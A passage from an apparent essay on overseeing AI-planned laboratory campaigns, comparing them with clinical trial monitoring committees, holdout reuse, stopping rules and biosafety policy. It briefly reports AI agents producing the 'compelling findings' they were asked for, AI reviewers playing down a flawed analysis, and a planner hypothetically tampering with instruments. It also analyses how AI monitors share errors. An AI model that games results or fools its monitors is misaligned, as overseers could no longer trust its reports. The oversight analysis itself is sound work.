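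Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a program called Thresholdout to prevent this. The analyst, who could be a person or a planner, works freely with separate training data but can reach the holdout only through the program. Each question asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy. Thresholdout then follows these steps:

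1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between the two answers with a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could have calculated anyway.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
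5. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

With 1,000 training results and a threshold of five percentage points, the planner would nearly always get back the training scores for the models that guess at random, so it could not tell which of them happened to do well on the holdout. For a model that scored 90% on the training data and 74% on the holdout, the planner would get back a figure near 74%, and the query would use up one unit of the budget.

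The noise hides the influence of any single result in the holdout. Computer scientists call this property differential privacy and first developed it to protect personal records. Because an analyst cannot detect that influence, they cannot fit a model to the quirks of individual results.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number that reveal overfitting has to grow more slowly than the square of its size. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than roughly $n^2$ questions from $n$ data points if an adversary who knows the true population chooses each question based on earlier answers. Thresholdout can answer more because it only has to provide new information when the analyst has overfitted.

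The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, and answers that are all accurate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, the published theorem requires a holdout of about 17 million results. If the planner had fixed the same 1,000 questions in advance, 530 results would be enough. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over the tightest possible ones, so the method may work with much less data than the theorem requires. But a laboratory with a few thousand stored results could not rely on the theorem.

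Shorter answers help too. Ten pass-or-fail answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and Dwork and colleagues show that seeing them raises the chance of a lucky pass on the next question by a factor of at most 1,024. If the planner has to stop at its first pass, the only sequence of answers it can see before any submission is all failures, so the extra factor disappears and only the ordinary correction for the number of submissions remains.

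All of this assumes the holdout is a random sample of the cases the question is about. Old results on six polymers are a poor guide to a seventh, and a newly invented coating has no stored results. The reusable holdout is therefore better suited to checking a planner's predictive models than its discoveries.

### Whether a planner can have a conflict of interest

A drug company profits if its drug succeeds, so ICH wants people with no stake in the outcome to handle the interim data. Some AI planners also have something like a stake. The AI agents that Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding usually produced one, and a company that trained its planner by rewarding announced discoveries would create the same pressure. A non-agentic planner with no goals of its own might seem to remove the problem.

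*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the formal case for such a system, the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI. LawZero, the nonprofit developing it, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) that the predictor has "no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about".

The case rests mainly on how developers would train the predictor. They would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happened after someone used its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. It also rules out subtler selection, such as choosing between versions of the predictor by their performance after deployment. A laboratory that ran five versions of a planner and kept the one with the most discoveries would break the rule, even though no version had received a reward.

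The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over many answers. Its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it treats people's stated goals as facts to explain and does not adopt them.

Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main theorem is

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

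$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody can directly calculate the real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training gives no reward for causing harm. They also assume that whoever chooses the data and the starting probabilities does so neutrally, and that explicit, audited rules govern any choice the surrounding software makes. So far the paper offers a design and a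 mathematical argument for it, but no finished method for preparing the training data. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that consequence-invariance is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour.

### What the safety case leaves out

The safety case depends on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors, which seriously limits its use against false scientific claims. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$, a figure they offer only as an illustration. But a single mistake can lead a planner to recommend a coating that peels. The safety case also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it does not cover the leaking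 seal in the catalyst example.

The 2026 argument also does not cover agentic systems built on top of the predictor, and a self-driving laboratory is likely to be one. According to the original proposal for Scientist AI, feeding the predictor's outputs and new observations back into the next query would be a way to turn it into an agent. An automated campaign does this in every cycle. The predictor may have no memory, but the laboratory's database supplies one, and the robots act on the predictor's answers. The argument therefore does not rule out the system developing goals of its own, though this does not mean that it will.

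In the original proposal, Bengio's team also warned that an AI system designing real experiments might tamper with its sources of information. A planner rewarded for reducing its uncertainty could do so by running a better experiment, or by changing an instrument's settings until every reading favoured one theory. The team suggested excluding such tampering from the experiments the system may consider, and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is reasoning about. A laboratory can add a simpler precaution by giving the planner no way to change calibration files or stored readings.

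Deliberate misuse is also excluded, and people can bias a campaign in less blatant ways. Suppose a company that sells purification equipment runs the catalyst experiment and starts by giving the impurity theory a probability of 95% instead of 50%. The catalyst then fails on purified feed, which is nine times as likely if heat is to blame than if impurities are. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the impurity theory to 68%, whereas from 50% it would have fallen to 10%. The planner has made no error and has no stake in the result, but its answer still suits the company. Bengio and colleagues warn that people might engineer the starting probabilities or the data collection to steer the system towards harmful outcomes.

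Drug trials have monitoring committees because the people who choose the question, pay for the trial and decide what to announce may have a stake in the result. The statistical software has no such stake, but the committee is still needed. Similarly, a non-agentic planner would remove one possible source of bias from a campaign, which is valuable, but the people in those roles would still need a check.

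### Who could take the committee's place

Fixed software can do the routine work of holding the sealed data, applying the threshold and logging every request for access, just as Liu and colleagues' software enforced the limits on their campaign. Anyone can inspect its rules, and it works as fast as the planner. However, it can't detect problems that its programmers did not anticipate, and the company's own administrators may be able to change it. An outside organisation should therefore host it, or at least keep a copy of the log.

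People are better at spotting the unexpected, and two or three outsiders might be enough for a materials campaign, including a statistician and a chemist who knows which familiar compounds could be mistaken for new ones. ICH's conditions for people with access to interim data suit these reviewers: no conflict of interest, no role in running the work and no position at the sponsor. The most knowledgeable outsider may work for a competitor, so confidentiality agreements matter as they do in trials. The reviewers' workload would stay manageable if they reviewed only the candidates submitted for a final test.

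A second AI system could read every result and raise objections within seconds. Scientist AI has a similar division between a part that proposes ideas and a part that judges them, which LawZero's *Research* page describes as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". But in the 2026 design, the guardrail that blocks harmful answers relies on the same predictor that produced them. If the predictor underestimates the danger of mixing two solvents, the guardrail will probably make the same mistake and approve the experiment.

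Using a model from another company is only a partial solution. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten large language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

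which matches their estimate. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure, as its nine judges provided only about two independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

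Even a modest correlation between errors matters when errors are rare. Suppose a planner and a reviewer each accept 5% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 1 in 400 false claims. With a correlation of 0.21, they would both accept about 1 in 80.

Similar training is a plausible cause of shared errors. The database behind the A-Lab's targets represented every compound as ordered, so two models trained on it could both overlook a disordered one, even if different companies built them. But the cause is not settled. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that large language models' errors are also correlated with those of another kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such judge. The paper lists shared training as one possible explanation, along with overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions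 and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't distinguish between them.

These studies tested AI systems as judges in general evaluation tasks, so the correlation could be higher or lower for laboratory results, but a laboratory can measure it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For a materials campaign, these examples could be past claims that chemists have since confirmed or rejected, provided that neither the planner nor the reviewer was trained on the verdicts.

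Until a laboratory has done this, it should treat the second AI's objections as a reason to call in a person, and its agreement as weak evidence. If the second AI accepts the same false claims as the planner, the laboratory would do better to spend the money on a measurement with a different kind of instrument than on a third model.

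## Reviewing and stopping a campaign that runs at machine speed

A data monitoring committee can recommend ending a trial early because the drug clearly works, the trial has little chance of showing a benefit, or the drug may be harming patients. The sponsor normally writes down beforehand what results would justify stopping.

### When a trial stops early

When a trial stops for benefit, patients on placebo no longer miss out on an effective drug. In the FDA draft, ICH says that such a stop typically requires highly persuasive results, in both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. Repeated looks at the data already require strict thresholds. ICH also advises caution because a trial that stops when its results look extreme will tend to overestimate the benefit, and because a shorter trial reveals less about side effects. For a drug that people may take for decades, such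 as a blood pressure tablet, regulators often expect a minimum number of patients and length of follow-up before a trial stops for benefit.

Stopping for futility means ending a trial that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the better dose in the blood pressure trial is one point behind placebo at the interim analysis, and patients' responses have a standard deviation of 10 points. For the trial to succeed, the second-stage patients would have to show a benefit of about 5.3 points. Even if the drug really lowers blood pressure by three points, the chance of seeing a benefit that large is only about 5%.

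ICH generally recommends that futility rules be non-binding, so the committee can continue the trial if other results look promising. Continuing does not raise the false positive rate, because the threshold for success is set without assuming that the trial will stop for futility.

Stopping for harm depends more on judgement. ICH sets out no separate rule for it and relies on the committee's duty to protect participants. *Advancing Real-Time Adaptive Platform Trials* (2025), a set of slides from a Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) meeting, is more specific. In it, Victoria Manax, who chairs a monitoring committee, says that a committee's charter should record its safety thresholds and that the committee needs to be told of adverse events immediately.

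The stopping rules for benefit and futility can apply to an AI-planned campaign with little change. A planner can send a coating to the confirmatory test once it reaches the target, or abandon a family of polymers after 200 failures. If it stops too early, the laboratory may lose a discovery, but nobody gets hurt. The rule for harm is harder to transfer because it relies on a committee that can review the evidence before the trial goes much further.

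### Thirteen thousand cycles between meetings

Monitoring committees often meet months apart. If a committee met every 90 days, a planner with ten-minute cycles would complete 12,960 cycles between meetings. The committee for the blood pressure trial considers one choice of dose before anyone acts on it, while a committee for the campaign would review nearly 13,000 choices that the equipment had already carried out.

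Software could instead send unusual cases to a person as they arise. If a laboratory ran 100 of these loops in parallel and referred 2% of cycles for review, reviewers would receive 288 cases a day. At 15 minutes each, the cases would take 72 hours to review, or nine eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

If only three reviewers work each day, they can clear 96 cases, and the other 192 join a queue. After a week the queue holds 1,344 cases, and a new one has to wait 14 days. The laboratory could make each loop pause until a reviewer has decided, but the campaign would then run at a third of its planned speed. Cutting each review to five minutes would prevent the queue, but reviewers might then do little more than approve whatever the software had flagged. A single reviewer spending 15 minutes on each case could keep up only if the software referred no more than one cycle in 450.

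### Results in minutes, harm in days

A campaign is hard to stop because of the feedback delay, the time between an experiment and the evidence that something went wrong. If every fault showed up immediately, the laboratory could halt after one bad experiment, whether a cycle took ten minutes or ten weeks.

ICH's warning about trials that enrol patients faster than they can measure the endpoint concerns the same kind of delay. A planner that waits for each reading avoids it for the quantity it is optimizing, but other consequences may take much longer to appear. Suppose a new solvent slowly weakens the seals on waste containers, which begin to leak after a week. The planner gets a good reading every ten minutes and keeps using the solvent. The number of experiments before a halt is

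$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\text{detection delay}}{\text{cycle time}} \times \text{parallel loops}$$

With a seven-day delay, each loop completes 1,008 cycles, so 100 loops run 100,800 experiments before anyone knows about the leak. The exposure for other delays, with ten-minute cycles, is:

| Detection delay | One loop | 100 loops |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6 | 600 |
| One day | 144 | 14,400 |
| Seven days | 1,008 | 100,800 |
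| 90 days | 12,960 | 1,296,000 |

The detection delay includes the time before somebody reads the warning. If a leak report joins the 14-day queue, the delay grows from seven days to 21, and the exposure rises to 302,400 experiments. The formula gives only the number of experiments, so the laboratory also has to consider their size, since a hundred thousand tiny droplets may be less dangerous than one large batch.

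Some work continues after a halt. ICH notes that data may keep accumulating after a trial reaches its stopping rule, and asks sponsors to report both the interim analysis and one that includes the later data. In a laboratory, some samples will still be in a furnace or an incubator. The emergency procedure has to specify what happens to them, because cutting the power or cooling halfway through a reaction may be more dangerous than letting it finish.

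### Halts, budgets, pauses and audits

An automatic halt stops the equipment within seconds, at any hour, when a measurement crosses a limit, such as a maximum temperature or gas concentration. A laboratory can also set a limit on readings from control samples to catch a failing instrument. If those readings follow a bell curve and the software checks them once per cycle, 14,400 times a day, a limit of three standard deviations above the mean will cause about 19 false halts a day. A limit of five will cause about one every eight months, but the software will miss smaller faults. An automatic halt also can't respond to problems that no sensor measures.

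An expiring budget stops the planner after a set time, number of experiments or quantity of material unless a person renews it. It limits failures that nobody notices, because the campaign stops even if the alarms are broken and the reviewers are away. It does not prevent harm within the budget, and people may renew it without checking the campaign or before there is useful evidence to check. For example, 100 loops use up a budget of 1,000 experiments in an hour and 40 minutes, so a person who renews it then cannot know about a leak that takes a week to appear.

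A better limit for slow harms is a cap on the number of experiments whose delayed results are still unknown. If the cap is 1,000, the planner can run that many at full speed but must then wait until people have inspected the earliest waste containers. Similarly, when drug developers first test a drug in people, they often give it to one or two volunteers and wait before treating the rest.

A mandatory pause requires a person's approval before the planner uses a new class of material or a larger scale, because earlier results may no longer apply. If a reactor becomes ten times as tall, wide and deep, the reaction can release 1,000 times as much heat, but the heat has only 100 times as much surface to escape through. A mixture that stayed cool in a vial may therefore boil in the larger vessel. Pauses can miss gradual changes, such as a planner raising the temperature one degree at a time, so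 they should be triggered by how far conditions have moved from the last ones a person approved.

In a sampled audit, a person examines randomly chosen cycles, including those that no software flagged. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to write a limit for, provided they are common. If a fault affects one cycle in 10, a reviewer who checks 32 of the day's 14,400 cycles has a 97% chance of seeing at least one case. The chance falls to just over a quarter if the fault affects one cycle in 100, and to about 3% if it affects one in 1,000.

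Most of these safeguards would probably fail to catch the leaking containers in the first week. The gas detectors would show nothing yet, and auditors checking individual cycles would find that each had gone as planned. A mandatory pause would help only if the reviewer thought to ask what the solvent does to the seals. The limit on unknown results would still keep the exposure to 1,000 experiments instead of 100,800.

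### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a campaign by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein without living cells. Each mixture contained an extract from bacteria, DNA that encodes the protein, and ingredients such as salts and sugars. The goal was to reduce the cost of making a green fluorescent protein that scientists often use in tests. The best mixture made it for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous published record of $698.

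Robots prepared the mixtures on plates that held 78 recipes, with four copies of each. The reactions usually incubated for 20 hours. GPT-5 then took about an hour to analyze the results and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months, and more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes in the whole project.

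People set up the campaign and changed it as it went along:

| Round | Plates | What people supplied or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Set the goal, ingredients and plate rules; improved the stock solutions during the round |
| 2 | 32 | Returned the first round's results to GPT-5 |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Supplied better DNA and bacterial extract, internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record |
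| 5 | 62 | Kept much the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | Scored GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts |

Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instrument protocols and loaded the materials. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators. Buntz's *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (2026) points out that the biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when people changed several things at once. Nobody can tell from that round how much of the gain came from GPT-5.

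A new round began about once a month on average, which is not an unusual interval for monitoring committee reviews, but each round covered nearly 5,000 recipes. The last three rounds took only two months. At that pace, a contaminated ingredient unnoticed for a week would have affected about 27 plates.

Software checked every design before it ran, including its ingredients, volumes and controls. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail these checks. Two faulty plates still passed. On one, GPT-5 had changed a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. On the other, a unit conversion error left each well with only two sugars, glucose and ribose. Smith and colleagues say they discovered both faults after the plates had run and tightened the software check after the overfilled plate.

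Scientific American gives a different account of what seems to be the overfilled plate. GPT-5 had just gained access to new ingredients and specified a negative amount of water to fit in as many as possible. Technicians saw the problem but ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume. If that is right, people noticed the fault in time to stop the run but chose not to, which did no harm in this case. The fault also followed a change of materials, and a mandatory pause at that point would have had someone examine the new designs closely.

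The campaign's results also suggest that the pause should cover changes of equipment. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a small tube but only 0.29 on the robots' plates at the same reaction volume. Smith and colleagues think oxygen probably caused the difference.

Extra review by an AI system did not clearly help. In the first three rounds, a second language model playing the part of a senior scientist scored the designs, but the best mixtures came from some high-scoring and some low-scoring designs.

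### Do human checkpoints help?

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out 280 social science projects on existing data, such as health surveys and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In the main experiment, 100 of the 200 runs went from research question to draft paper without interruption, and the agents wrote their own analysis code. In the other 100, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

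Three experts found at least one critical flaw in 72 of the 100 unsupervised runs and 16 of the 100 supervised ones. However, Zhu and colleagues did not count a supervised run as a failure if a person refused to publish it because of a flaw, and the unsupervised version had no such option. The share of runs that could not support their causal claims is a fairer comparison of the research itself. It fell from 69% without supervision to 35% with it.

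Of the supervised runs, 35 had a weak causal method but only 16 counted as failures, which implies that people stopped at least 19 of the flawed runs. At most 81 papers would then have passed the last checkpoint, and about a fifth or more of those were still flawed, so approval did not guarantee that a paper was sound.

To separate the effect of the checkpoints from that of the fixed code, Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more projects. The number of failures was:

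| | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the AI agents | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The fixed code seems to have helped at least as much as the people did. Among runs with fixed code, seven failed without checkpoints and four failed with them. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if checkpoints had no effect. The results suggest that both measures help, but 20 runs per group are too few to show how much each contributed.

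In one case, the agents compared rural and urban people to find out whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme, but a statistical test showed that their trends had differed before it began. The AI reviewers at first played down the problem and suggested ways around it, but the person at the final checkpoint refused to approve the paper.

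The checkpoints seemed most useful on unfamiliar data. Failures fell from 22 of 25 runs to four on the Qing-dynasty registers, which seldom appear in the medical literature, and from 16 to five on a standard survey of older Chinese adults. This only weakly supports concentrating people's attention on new materials and methods, because the comparison involves only four datasets.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at the checkpoints, but each run took the AI system 20 to 25 minutes. If each of the three approvals took 15 minutes, a reviewer would need 45 minutes per run and could not keep up with even one continuous stream of runs. Checkpoints are therefore more practical at the few points where a campaign changes direction or announces a result than in every cycle.

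### Who is watching at night

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes overnight supervision at the A-Lab. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots stop, and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

This automatic halt with a person on call suits mechanical faults. It would not have helped with the laboratory's disputed discoveries, because the robots were working properly when the software misinterpreted the X-ray patterns. The agent in Liu and colleagues' study also worked within limits enforced by other software, overnight and without hearing from its researcher.

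Scientific American reports that the Innovative Genomics Institute in California runs a $1 million automated system for studying cattle microbes with only one automation engineer and one microbiologist. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. If 2% of those needed a 15-minute review, the reviews would take 275 people working full-time. Recursion would have little reason to review that many, though, because most of its experiments are images of cells on small plates.

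Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, told NPR (*Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*) that she used to rush her designs to leave time for setting up the experiment by hand. She now spends longer on the design and leaves the robots to carry it out overnight.

### Faster trials and slow experiments

Clinical trials are getting faster, which narrows the gap between them and AI-planned campaigns. According to CTTI, the I-SPY breast cancer platform trial takes about three weeks to go from submitting a protocol change to opening the new version at its hospitals. Committees for adaptive trials meet more often than those for traditional trials and time their reviews to the planned decisions, according to Manax's slides.

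In April 2026 the FDA announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen had begun trials in which FDA scientists can see safety signals and endpoints as the data come in. Important data can otherwise take years to reach the agency. The trials are in a type of lymphoma and in small-cell lung cancer, according to RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* reports that the FDA will see only measures it agreed on with the companies in advance. A self-driving laboratory could give an outside monitor a similar live view of a few safety measurements.

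Real-time reporting delivers information about an effect faster but does not make the effect appear sooner. The HEALEY trial of treatments for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, has frequent interim analyses, yet its main endpoint still takes 36 weeks.

Many laboratory experiments are slow as well. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At 15 minutes each, one chemist could have reviewed them in just over five hours a day, so the laboratory's speed does not explain why nobody recognised the known compounds. Ginkgo's robots ran fewer than three plates a day on average over the six rounds, and checking each for 15 minutes would have taken about 40 minutes a day.

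Laboratories working at this pace can have a person look at every result, and need to rely on sampling only if their campaigns become much faster or larger. But a reviewer who reads every result the day it arrives still won't see a leak that takes a week to develop, so even a slow campaign should limit how many experiments it runs before the delayed results are in.

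## Research ethics when there are no participants but others may be harmed

A leaking waste container at a self-driving laboratory may harm cleaners, refuse workers or neighbours, none of whom volunteered for the research. Ethics review boards were created to protect volunteers, so a board copied from clinical trials might do little for the neighbours.

### What researchers owe to participants

The US Congress created a commission in 1974 to identify the ethical principles for research on people. Doctors from the US Public Health Service had studied Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, for decades without treating them. In the Belmont Report, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1979) identified the principles as respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

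In a clinical trial, respect for persons requires informed consent, which means patients must understand what will happen to them and be free to refuse or leave. Beneficence requires a favourable balance of risk and benefit, and justice requires fair selection of participants. For example, a sponsor shouldn't choose poor patients for their ease of recruitment when testing a drug that only richer patients will be able to buy.

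Randomized trials also need equipoise, which is real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Without it, doctors would knowingly give some of their patients the worse treatment. An individual doctor may have a hunch about which is better, as long as informed doctors still disagree.

Equipoise can disappear as results come in, and statisticians take this into account when they design trials. In the blood pressure trial, 100 patients take the dose that the committee later drops, compared with 200 if all three arms had continued to the end.

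Changing the odds of assignment can also spare some patients the worse treatment. If outcomes vary equally in both arms, a trial with 150 patients on the better treatment and 75 on the worse one is as precise as a trial with 100 on each. The unequal trial needs 25 more patients in total, but 25 fewer receive the worse treatment. Many people would think that a good trade, although nobody knows at the start which treatment should get the larger group.

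### When the worse option is a failed reaction

A planner comparing two catalysts can run 100 reactions with each, because that is the cheapest way to reach a given precision and a catalyst, unlike a patient, is not wronged by a poor result. It can also choose experiments that it expects to fail, such as heating a coating until it cracks to find its limit, whereas a doctor could not raise a patient's dose until it killed them.

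A campaign can therefore be more thorough than a trial. The laboratory can return to an option it dropped, repeat its failures and run as many controls as its resources allow. It also has no ethical reason to stop a confirmatory test early when the results look good, so it can avoid the overestimates that early stopping causes.

When an experiment has no human participants, the remaining reasons for restraint are cost, waste, hazards and harm to animals. GPT-5 planned a protein campaign that covered more than 36,000 recipes, according to Scientific American. The reactions contained no living cells, and a bad recipe wasted some ingredients and space on a plate. There would be stronger reasons to limit failures in a campaign that used toxic solvents, because somebody has to dispose of the solvents.

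Experiments on animals call for restraint for much the same reason that clinical trials do, which is that they can harm their subjects. If each cycle used ten mice, 1,000 cycles would use 10,000. A planner that scores experiments only by information or yield does not count harm to the animals, so people have to include that harm in the score or cap the number of animals.

### Campaigns that do experiment on people

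A campaign that experiments on people falls under the full human-subjects rules, even if software chooses every experiment. In the United States, the Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The FDA has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, including company-funded trials. Both sets of rules normally require informed consent and approval by an ethics review board.

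Informed consent is difficult to obtain when the hypotheses are not fixed in advance, because a consent form has to describe the treatments a participant might receive and cannot describe one the planner has not yet devised. If the planner proposed a new treatment midway through a trial, the researchers would need approval from the ethics board and usually new consent from the participants.

The Common Rule can also apply when nobody visits the laboratory, because it covers research on private information or biological samples if researchers can identify the people they came from. An AI-planned campaign that uses tumour samples may therefore need a review board's approval, unlike one that tests paint.

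### The exclusion of long-range effects

A paint campaign would never reach an ethics review board, because it has no participants. A laboratory might respond by creating a similar board for all its AI-planned campaigns. But if the new board used the same rules, it would still overlook people who may be harmed without being participants.

Under the Common Rule (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)), a review board should weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. Under the same provision, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as the effects of the research on public policy.

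Some institutions exclude a study's long-range effects from its benefits as well as its risks. For example, University of Nevada, Reno's *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* bars investigators and the board from counting the long-range effects of a single study as benefits.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research with people, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that boards consider people outside a study when the risk to them is more than minimal. The committee points out that the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who probably caught syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study.

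SACHRP separates the harms a board should consider from those it should ignore partly by "causal proximity", or how directly the research causes the harm. In one of its examples, a study of aggression in the brothers of young offenders, the board should consider the stigma that the study itself could bring to the families. The findings might also lead a government to put such families under surveillance, but that harm is outside the board's remit because it depends on later decisions by other people.

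Applied to laboratory research, the same test gives these answers:

| Harm | How it comes about | For a board to consider? |
|---|---|---|
| A participant in a gene therapy trial passes on the virus that carries the gene | Directly from the trial | Yes |
| Solvent leaks from a laboratory's waste and makes a neighbour ill | Directly from the experiment | Yes, if the study has participants, though a safety committee may handle it |
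| Someone uses a published recipe to make a poison | Through another person's later decision | No |

In some AI-planned campaigns, the main danger is information about how to make a poison. A planner looking for a safer pesticide might find a compound that is unusually toxic to people. A few milligrams in a sealed vial pose little risk, but the file that describes the compound is easy to copy and could help others make more. The people they harmed would not have consented, and a review board following clinical trial rules would not count the risk to them.

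The exclusion has good reasons behind it. Board members know about consent forms and risks to patients, but they have no special skill in predicting how governments or criminals will use a discovery. A board with the power to block research over its possible influence on policy could become a censor. SACHRP also acknowledges the worry about "mission creep", in which boards take on so many duties that they neglect participants. It suggests boards rely on more expert committees where these exist.

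Asking everyone outside the laboratory for consent would not work. Nobody can list all the people a toxic compound might one day harm, and if each neighbour could veto an experiment, hardly any would go ahead. As a partial substitute, some medical research networks consult a community advisory board while developing a study, according to SACHRP. For the most serious dangers, public rules usually take the place of consent.

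### Committees and rules for outside risks

Biosafety committees deal with accidents. According to SACHRP, US institutions set them up for research with hazardous biological agents and with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. The committees assess the risks to workers, public health, agriculture and the environment. Animal-care committees review experiments on animals, including whether researchers could use fewer animals or cause them less suffering.

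Dual-use review covers research that could do serious harm if someone misused it or if a dangerous organism escaped. The US rules have changed repeatedly. The government introduced a new policy in 2024 and quickly rescinded it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement. While federal agencies worked on one, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued a notice on suspending or terminating dangerous gain-of-function research (listed in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

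The White House approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the US office for health emergencies, explains that the policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain international research. Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each attest that a project is not in a prohibited category before it proceeds. An independent body will review potentially dangerous research.

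The new U.S. policy on dangerous gain-of-function research applies based on what the research might produce. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes such research as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, which include making it spread more easily and weakening the protection that vaccines give. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund.

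On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how it will work. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, who check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

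An institution that violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and bills are pending in both chambers.

The United Kingdom and the European Union divide the work differently. Their main laws on laboratory biosafety and animal research date from between 1986 and 2014, and synthesis screening is the area where they have been considering new rules:

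| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | Committee review of work with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA at institutions with NIH support for it | Risk assessment for work with genetically modified organisms; the regulator must be notified of riskier work | Risk assessment and notification for work with genetically modified microorganisms |
| Dual use | Funding ban and review for federally funded research, triggered by its possible outcomes | Duty to notify the government when premises hold listed pathogens or toxins | Export licence for listed items and technology; ethics checks on EU research grants |
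| Synthesis screening | Certified suppliers for federally funded buyers, phased in to October 2027 | Voluntary guidance, published in October 2024 | Legal duties on suppliers, proposed in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act |
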